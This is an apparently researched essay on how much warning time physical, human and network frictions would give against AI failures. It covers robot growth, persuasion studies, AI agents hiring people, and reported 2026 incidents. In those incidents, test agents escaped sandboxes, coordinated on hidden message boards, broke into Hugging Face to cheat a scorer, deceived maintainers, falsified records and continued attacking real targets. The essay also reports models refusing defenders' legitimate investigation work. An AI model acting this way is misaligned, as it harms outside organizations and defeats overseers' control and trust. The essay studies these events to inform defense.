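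Even the highest of those figures is far below 100 million. But the estimates are for an expansion run by ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers, and they leave out robots that help build more robots. Denain and Rivière expect such robots to speed up the expansion after the first few waves of production.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast the economy could grow if robots built robots. He uses US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. Today, extra factories are of little use without extra workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If factories could also make the workers, the economy could reinvest nearly everything it produced. The mathematician John von Neumann developed a method for finding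 the maximum growth rate of such an economy. Binder applies it to the 2017 tables and calculates that physical output could double roughly every year. Allowing for construction time, doubling would still take well under two years. If people consumed half the output, it would take 20 months.

Other calculations that assume full automation give similar results. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's more technical account, lists several, including one from 2025 by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, who also wrote of an "industrial explosion". But the shared assumption of full automation largely determines their results, so their agreement is weak evidence that such growth will happen.

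Binder's figure is for the fastest that a fully automated economy could grow. He expects a much slower start, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. The early changes would be extremely visible. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for machinery and builders, and factories might hire more people for a while.

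Binder also considers what would happen if some tasks resisted automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Lee's Chilean mine is a problem for this argument. An accountant in Ohio whom AI has replaced can't do the last 1% of the work in the Atacama Desert without moving there and learning the job. Binder may be right that there would be enough workers but underestimate how long it would take to get them where they are needed.

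Most economists expect much slower growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked them about a scenario in which, among other advances, robots perform every task in autonomous factories. On average they gave a 14% chance that 2030 would most resemble that scenario. Even in that scenario, the median economist predicted US growth of 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in about 20 years. This forecast isn't directly comparable with Binder's, because he counts physical output, while GDP depends on prices, which could collapse if machines made everything. Still, Binder complains that economists usually avoid his question by denying that AI will become so capable. These economists accepted the premise for the exercise, and most still expected growth within the range of recent history.

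If Binder is right, people would have a few years, instead of a few decades, to respond to harms that depend on industrial expansion. That is enough time to pass a law, but if a country waited two years to learn what its rival's robots were for, the rival could have four times the output by then.

### Trial and error

Many stories of AI catastrophe require AI to invent new technology, which is a different problem from building more of a known machine. Lee challenges this step in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in Understanding AI of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can't predict what AI systems will do because they grow these systems instead of designing them. Lee agrees, but asks why a superintelligent AI would find living organisms, wars or elections any easier to predict. At some point it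 would have to run experiments in the real world, which are slow and often fail.

*Contra EY* concludes from the history of earlier technologies that AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots for its supply chain. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working airplane, and another 23 passed before anyone mass-produced one. LEDs took at least 30 years to get from the laboratory to commercial lighting. Lockheed worked much faster during the Second World War, designing and building a jet fighter in 143 days, but it was building on decades of earlier work.

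That estimate is too confident. One commenter replied that the long intervals include years when hardly anyone was working on the problem or when the necessary materials didn't exist. The intervals can therefore be far longer than the experiments required.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general argument in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on their book's website. They concede that fast thinking doesn't speed everything up equally, and use the analogy of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel by horse. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes. But the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast, and no car could get it below an hour.

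Yudkowsky and Soares argue, however, that a good enough thinker can shorten the hour in the store too. It may find the answer in existing data, or test a design in simulation, which is how some AI systems have learned to control robots. It can run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel instead of one slow, reliable one. It can also skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its guesses is right. One of their examples is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 but astronomers did not test on new observations until an eclipse in 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares say the wait held up no real progress because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

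This argument is persuasive for knowledge but less so for machines. Engineers can test whether a robot's elbow will last ten years by running it under heavy loads for a few months, but they then have to assume that it wears out the same way under normal loads. A simulation can't reveal a flaw in the metal that nobody modeled. Running a thousand tests at once requires manufacturing a thousand elbows.

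Their other example, the Human Genome Project, supports both sides. Scientists expected it to take 15 years and finished in 13, mapping most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. Thirteen years is still a long time, which supports Lee's view. But anyone who had judged the project's speed by its first decade would have badly underestimated its pace at the end, and people who rely on slow trial and error for warning could make the same mistake.

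In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is over how quickly AI would transform the physical world. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Some people expect physical technology to change little for some months while AI improves itself, and then to advance by centuries within months or even days. Others think AI would first have to automate its own factories, so the world would become unrecognizable over several years and people would see physical signs early. Cotra suspects that most skeptics expect research to speed up only modestly or not at all. The friction argument holds up well if the skeptics are right. If AI has to build factories first, frictions would give people some time to correct failures. In the fastest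 scenario they would give almost none, because people outside the AI companies would see little change until it was too late to respond.

### Harms that copy themselves

Robots multiply slowly because somebody has to build each one, but living things reproduce on their own. A virus needs no factory or supply chain, since it reproduces in the cells of the people it infects and spreads through their ordinary contacts and travel.

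Confirmed cases of COVID-19 in the United States rose from about 1,000 on March 11, 2020, to more than 100,000 on March 27, doubling about every 2.4 days. Doctors were also testing more people, so infections probably grew more slowly, perhaps doubling every three days. At that rate, robot production would take 40 days to grow from 10,000 a year to 100 million, which is 13.3 doublings. Epidemics grow this fast only briefly, because people stay at home or become immune, but that can be long enough to fill hospitals.

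The detection lag made things worse. People typically developed symptoms about five days after infection and then waited for a test, so by the time their cases were counted, the epidemic had doubled at least once or twice. Friction also held up the vaccine while the virus kept spreading. *Contra EY* lists Moderna's vaccine as an example of unusually fast engineering, because the company made a first batch 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. At the early rate, 45 days is enough for 15 doublings, and the trials and manufacturing lasted until December, when US regulators authorized the vaccine.

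Crop diseases and invasive insects also spread by reproducing, though often over seasons instead of days. Physical harms are slow when they depend on things that people or machines have to manufacture one at a time, but others can be fast.

This matters for AI because someone might use it to start an epidemic deliberately. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may make the necessary information easier to get, but argue that an attacker would still need materials, access to specialized equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Each gives society a chance to stop the attack. For example, companies that make genetic material can screen orders, and governments can track who has access to dangerous substances. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

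The reply is strong, but all of that friction comes before a pathogen is released. After release, infections double every few days, however much difficulty the attacker had beforehand. The obstacles are also far less conspicuous than a robot factory, so people get a warning only if someone is checking the orders.

### Surviving without people

AI needs to be self-sufficient specifically to survive after people are gone. Cotra points out that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. The slow growth of robot fleets and automated mines therefore protects against human extinction caused by an AI that aims to keep existing, and measuring that growth is useful.

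AI's dependence on human labor protects people from only some failures. *Contra EY* acknowledges that an AI system that doesn't care about its own survival has no reason to wait for robots. Misuse and software faults can also cause harm whether or not AI could outlive humanity. For example, a faulty program can black out a city even if it can't build a power plant. In the same reader discussion, Lee agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He wants them to keep it away from weapons and essential infrastructure, so his confidence depends partly on restraint that he admits they may not show.

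Cotra says an AI system doesn't need robots to take control if people do the physical work for it. She asked Lee about a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency, in which people with no special training wear cameras and earpieces and AI tells them what to do. They could run a chip plant without knowing how, because the AI would supply the expertise. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can affordably do everything people do.

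Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI production would still need. Cotra imagines millions of robots helped by only thousands of people, while Lee thinks the number of people would be closer to tens of millions, because so many of the remaining jobs are in different places. Cotra would like researchers to map every step of AI production and track how many people it still needs. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a small group that AI had coerced or won over might be enough to keep production going. Lee also doubts that people would tolerate such an arrangement.

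## The need for human cooperation

An AI system without robots needs people to do its physical work. Some observers find this reassuring because the people it relies on may not cooperate. They can refuse, which blocks a step until the system finds someone else, or they can delay it by asking questions and waiting for a manager. They can also notice that something is wrong and report it, which ends the detection lag if the report reaches someone able to act.

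How much protection this gives depends on how the system gets help. Suppose it needs a parcel moved across a city. It could persuade someone that the delivery serves a good cause, pay someone who doesn't ask why, or deceive someone about the contents. It could also add the parcel to a courier company's schedule, and a driver would deliver it as part of an ordinary day's work without knowing they were helping the system.

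### Persuasion

Persuasion should be the slowest and most conspicuous of these routes, because the other person has to hear the argument, think about it and agree, and afterwards knows roughly what they agreed to. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They reasoned that computers win at chess because people calculate slowly, but that calculating speed matters little in persuasion, where skilled people already do about as well as possible.

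*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI directly with trained people. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

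| Persuader | Number | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 12.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, were well placed to win. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

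AI's advantage in persuasion came from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Human slowness does seem to matter here, at least when the persuasion is by text.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

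These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning more than their prediction. They had already discussed an earlier test in which people donated a £20 bonus to charity. They objected that people often donate voluntarily, so the test is weak evidence about whether AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous. The same objection applies to a £1 bonus, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the low stakes as a limitation.

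The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. Fading would be a serious problem for an AI system that needed people to run a chip plant for years under its direction. It would hardly matter for the parcel, because the helper only has to stay convinced until it is delivered.

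Persuasion is much weaker when it is hidden. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which AI openly tried to change their minds. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. Measured in standard deviations of attitude, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, a smaller difference but still more than tenfold.

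An AI system looking for helpers may therefore have to choose between persuading people and going unnoticed. The experiment doesn't prove that it always must, because the covert chatbot waited for users to bring up economic policy, which some may rarely have done.

Outside experiments, most people don't engage with chatbots that try to persuade them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10 to 20% of those kept the conversation going for an hour or more. Tadepalli reasonably considers this a poor way to win an election. But at those rates, texting 100,000 people would lead to conversations of at least an hour with 170 to 340 of them, which could be enough for an AI system that needs only one helper. The system would also have sent suspicious messages to almost 100,000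 other people, any of whom could report them.

People resist persuasion better when they know what a chatbot is trying to do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies in which a short warning helped protect participants against political persuasion. The warning said that chatbots can be set up to persuade and may give one-sided information. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), showing people the chatbot's aim and exact instructions before the conversation reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues tested, whereas a simple label had only a small effect. A system recruiting accomplices would have no reason to reveal its instructions, so someone else would have to warn people.

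Neither Hackenburg's team nor Velez's asked anyone to do something dangerous, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to let them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) came somewhat closer in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They studied how 233 people responded to AI that steered them toward harmful choices about money and personal conflicts, and concluded that people are susceptible. But making a bad purchase is very different from committing a crime for a stranger, so nobody has yet properly tested Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

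### Payment

An AI agent can save the time it takes to convince someone to help by paying them. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people through a software interface. Its website advertises more than 787,000 profiles listing over 100 countries. An agent can post a task, choose a worker and specify what proof of completion it needs, such as a photograph. The site holds the money until the requester approves the proof. Posting a task takes moments, but the agent still has to wait for the worker to finish it.

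Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings public on a hiring site on one day in February 2026. Ninety-nine had been posted through channels meant for software. People can automate postings too, so this doesn't show that AI agents decided to hire anyone, but one account with the name of a coding assistant was posting small tasks. The median price was $25 per worker, and the median listing attracted 29 applications. Some requesters wanted workers to create fraudulent accounts or impersonate people. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 listings with one false alarm, but the site wasn't using such rules.

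Far more people are offering to work than requesters are hiring. The 303 listings had room for 12,049 workers, and requesters had filled only 295 of those places. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 genuine tasks on RentAHuman and a smaller rival at the end of May. About half required physical action, and requesters had already canceled more than half. Only 72 had a label identifying the requester as an agent or bot, and these came from 20 account names. A third marketplace had no jobs. AI agents can hire people today, but there is little sign that they do so often.

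Paying someone creates records, including an account, a transfer of money and usually some proof. Almost a third of the tasks in YeckehZaare's audit also required workers to prove their identity. Investigators could reconstruct a great deal from these records afterwards, but the worker knows much less at the time. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the site's data described the requester as "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the software channels. Workers also see the task but not its purpose, so someone who photographs the back entrance of a building may not know there is anything to report.

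### Deception

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgment by deceiving them. Deception used to take time because someone had to research the victim and maintain a false identity, but AI can do much of that work quickly. A lie can go unnoticed for as long as the victim believes it, but a victim who sees through it has a strong reason to alert others.

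AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes AI agents that tried to deceive real people without being told to. The institute had given seven AI models a cybersecurity challenge and internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. It also sent people messages and files intended to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

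The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. But the refusal didn't stop the agent. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The unauthorized activity began on July 25, but AISI's staff didn't learn of it until July 28, from an alert about unusual network traffic. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

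The test conditions made this behavior more likely. AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and a mistake in some of the instructions led agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. It is unclear whether the agent understood that its targets were real. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reports two interpretations. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is not surprised that an AI system hacks when someone asks it to, and worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety company Apollo Research, finds it alarming that models from several developers behave this way even though the developers have enormous incentives to prevent it. People stopped the attack, but AISI says that in several cases they only narrowly succeeded and that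 success depended on human vigilance.

Software maintainers expect strangers to send them bad code, and checking it is part of their job. People are much worse at spotting falsehoods in conversation. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with almost 4,000 Americans. The models could increase belief as well as reduce it, and participants misled by AI reported more trust in it than those it had corrected. Later corrections reversed the damage, so deceived helpers may change sides quickly if somebody explains the deception before they deliver the parcel.

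### Ordinary work

A system that can issue routine instructions inside an organization may not have to recruit anyone. If an AI agent handles a company's purchasing, warehouse staff and drivers will treat its orders like any others. The work takes no longer than usual, and nobody sees an odd request. Similarly, now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, the company's engineers help carry out the model's work by doing their jobs.

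Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptical of requiring a person to approve every action, because this safeguard removes much of the benefit of automation. They expect that the person will usually end up approving actions without really checking them, or that the company will lose to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, and limits on what a system can access. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, calls for experiments on whether supervisors notice planted errors and how their performance changes when they are tired or overseeing several agents at once. Until researchers know more, a company shouldn't assume that a person who approved an action actually checked it.

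### How many people, and how much each one knows

Suppose each helper has a 5% chance of recognizing the danger and reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* helpers reports it is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 14% for three helpers and 92% for fifty. If each helper sees only a harmless-looking fragment and the chance per person falls to one in a thousand, the chance of a report with fifty helpers is only 5%. Real people's decisions aren't independent, because colleagues who fear the same boss may all keep quiet, and one suspicious worker can alert everyone else.

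The need for human cooperation makes it harder to build something like the secret army that Lee imagined, because that would take many people who understood what they were building. Some work is also hard to divide so that nobody sees its purpose. Whoever assembles a dangerous device has to handle the parts together, and anyone skilled enough to do that can probably tell what the device is.

The need for human cooperation does little to hold back a plan that requires only a few people, or one that splits into errands that each make sense on their own. For example, one person could rent a storage unit, another could receive a package and a third could move it, and none of them would have a reason to refuse. Using more people doesn't necessarily make such a plan slower, because they can work at the same time. Some of the RentAHuman listings had room for 500 workers.

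A marketplace can spot a pattern more easily than its workers can, because it can compare tasks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends filters that examine combinations of innocent-looking steps instead of judging each step separately. But an agent could spread its tasks across several accounts and marketplaces, so that each company, like each worker, would see only part of the plan.

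## Software and networks, where harm needs no physical step

A physical plan needs people to carry it out, even when it is split into harmless errands. But a computer program can copy files, change records or shut down services on another computer over a network without anyone building, shipping or approving anything. The time people have to correct a failure then depends on how fast the program spreads or gains access, and on how soon someone notices.

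### Ten minutes in 2003

The SQL Slammer worm is a useful limit case because researchers measured its spread closely. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file. Slammer began spreading across the internet on Saturday, January 25, 2003, at about half past midnight in New York. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its growth from the traffic it sent to networks they were monitoring. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet, and it infected at least 75,000 in total.

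If a monitoring team had raised the alarm when the worm had infected only 100 machines, the worm would have needed about 9.4 more doublings to reach 67,500, or 90% of 75,000. At its initial rate, that would have taken 80 seconds. Growth slowed after about three minutes, so the team would have had longer to respond, but still less than ten minutes. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes, and at that rate the same growth would have taken almost six hours.

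People responded to Slammer quickly by human standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking its traffic, which was easy to recognize and used a channel that little else depended on. But the earliest blocks came long after the worm had infected nearly every machine it could. They relieved congested networks and did nothing to limit the spread. Moore and colleagues concluded that administrators had no conceivable way to respond to a threat this fast, so defenses would have to be automatic. (Microsoft had released a fix about six months earlier, but tens of thousands of machines still lacked it.)

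The Slammer worm met some friction, because its copies soon competed with one another for network capacity, which slowed its growth. But by then the congestion was itself the harm. Slammer contained no code to destroy anything, yet it led to canceled flights and failed cash machines. Moore and colleagues also noted that people could find infected machines only because the worm kept sending traffic. If it had stopped after ten minutes, they might have needed hours or days to identify the attack.

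The Slammer worm was fast partly because it was simple. It could exploit only one flaw in one family of database software. An AI agent works far more slowly but can try something else when its first approach fails.

### The warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the early signs to the spring.

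OpenAI ran its agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and supplied them with software through an internal service called Artifactory. On May 8, an agent in training received a task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It tried to get internet access through Artifactory and failed. On May 12, another agent needed a missing file and left a note in Artifactory to ask whether anyone had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through it. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden access around that time.

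On June 11, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent experimental model, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) compiled from the company's talk at a security conference (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This model could read what earlier models had left on the message board.

The next warning came during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. On June 26, agents taking the test gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

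This mistake is understandable. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert about it can look like a sign that the test is working.

The agents carried on for another week and overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had administrator access, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They blocked the route the agents had used and brought a rebuilt version online early on July 6. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

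### The break-in

Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. Later that day they set up a new message board.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this board by July 13 and more than 70,000 messages and files. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message, so their number at first doubled roughly every hour or faster. Later growth depended on OpenAI, which launched more batches of agents on July 10 and 11 without knowing about the campaign they would join.

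About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to cheat on ExploitGym. Hugging Face thinks they were trying to steal the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. They ran from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, according to the company's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Of these, 7,677 took place on July 11, an average of one every 11 seconds, according to the daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

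That day, a Saturday, the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 and first ran their own commands there at 16:07. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single program on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters, the groups of linked computers that run the platform. They later downloaded four private code repositories. Their last recorded action came after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access.

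By then the campaign was already shrinking. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why.

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

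At 12:03 on July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its network. Its responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of the machine running Artifactory and created an administrator account. One agent also solved its assigned ExploitGym task three minutes before the shutdown began.

OpenAI still hadn't connected any of this with Hugging Face. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder had stolen them, which meant the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

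That day, OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It disclosed its role publicly on July 21. Its staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work using the model family mainly responsible, and on July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the main model. It then found another version still in light use and shut it down on July 29.

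### Eleven days to notice, hours to act

The table compares these intervals, counting the second escape to the internet as the onset. All times are UTC.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's detection lag | July 8, 00:06 (agents reach the internet) | July 19, 12:03 (alert) | 11.5 days |
| Recorded campaign | July 9, 02:28 | July 13, 14:14 | 4.5 days |
| Time inside Hugging Face | July 11, 04:38 | July 13, 14:14 | 2.4 days |
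| End of campaign to OpenAI's alert | July 13, 14:14 | July 19, 12:03 | 5.9 days |
| OpenAI's response, to the first stops | July 19, 12:03 | July 19, 17:37 | 5.6 hours |
| OpenAI's response, to the last shutdown | July 19 | July 29 | 10 days |

The detection lag was more than two and a half times as long as the campaign. OpenAI received its alert almost six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, too late to prevent it. The alert wasn't about Hugging Face, and if the agents had gone quiet after July 13, OpenAI might have taken even longer to learn what they had done.

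More than three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and their first success against Hugging Face. The team needed under six hours to start shutting down the tests, so it could have prevented the break-in if it had noticed the problem on July 8, or even on July 10. By this count, the attack succeeded because the team noticed too late.

But July 8 is a generous starting date for OpenAI, because its responders saw much of the problem on June 27 and were able to act then. If we date detection to June 27, the detection lag was about a day, and OpenAI had two weeks to respond before the break-in at Hugging Face. The response took 23 days, if it ended when OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20. Friction gave the staff plenty of time, but they didn't recognize the emergency and decided that they didn't need to use that time.

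OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the signs. It has since expanded a system that monitors the models' written reasoning, and calculates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is several times the five and a half hours the team needed in July. Under the new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of June 27 more directly than the expanded monitoring does, because the monitoring tool in June had worked.

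Hugging Face noticed much sooner than OpenAI, though accounts differ on exactly when. Its statement of Thursday, July 16 says it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests July 13. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests July 11. In either case, detection and response together took less than two and a half days. noze reports that several of the company's security systems picked up signs of the attack while it was happening, but that nobody had connected them or raised their priority. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

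Hugging Face could contain the attack only on its own network. It didn't know who was running the agents, so it couldn't ask the operator to stop them, and they continued attacking OpenAI's systems until July 19. To contain the whole attack, the two companies had to compare what they knew, which they did a week after Hugging Face had cut off the intruder. Governments are slower still. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December, about five months after the companies disclosed what their models had done.

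### Why so little was lost

A defender of the friction argument could fairly point out that the damage was limited. The agents opened only five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers, all of which seem to have been connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models, datasets or software that its users download. It detected the attack without OpenAI's help and began replacing the stolen credentials before OpenAI knew its agents had taken them.

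This counts in favor of ordinary security work, but the agents' aim, which was to pass a test, probably limited the damage more than the defenders' speed did. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who noticed that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it requested only a simulation. The agents also gained the ability to change some of Hugging Face's source code. They opened one draft proposal for a change, which never reached any released software.

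The agents had administrator-level access for at least 33 hours before their last recorded action. Someone who wanted to delete data or hold it for ransom could have done a great deal in that time. The small losses are therefore better evidence of what these agents were trying to do than of how long a company can expect to have to respond.

The agents were running without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products. When the company later ran its automatic review system on a sample of the transcripts, the system flagged most of the dangerous actions. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product also cut the models' tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of its level under test conditions. So the incident is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will do something similar. It is better evidence about what happens inside AI companies,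 where the most capable models run first and sometimes with the fewest restrictions.

### AI on the defenders' side

Hugging Face used AI both to detect the attack and to work out what had happened. Language models in its monitoring system sort through security data for signals that a person should look at, and a combination of these signals exposed the intrusion. The company then ran AI agents over the full record of the attack to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

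The saving matters because an automated attack can produce more activity than human investigators can review. If a person spent one minute on each of 17,600 actions, reading them all would take 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face judged it impractical to reconstruct the attack by hand. A simple search of the logs also found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had disguised their traffic. The company found the rest only after working out how the traffic was disguised.

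The defenders faced a friction that the attackers didn't. Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, Forlini reports, but they refused much of the work because their safety rules couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders under attack from an advanced model need tools nearly as capable within hours or even minutes. A company that has to find, install and test such a model during an attack will lose some of the time it has to respond.

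AI-assisted analysis also has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI services to study around 1,300 transcripts. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. Their report appeared on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack ended.

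Hugging Face contained the attack before fully understanding it. Faster analysis helps people understand a failure, but someone still has to decide how to respond. OpenAI's responders understood a good deal on June 27.

### Three break-ins that nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

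Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open, so they reached the internet without escaping from a sandbox. They treated real companies as part of the exercise. In all four of its runs against the same company, one model, Opus 4.7, recognized that the target was real and carried on. It obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.

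Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Its response took less than a day, but the earliest incidents had gone undetected for about 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when in April they occurred.

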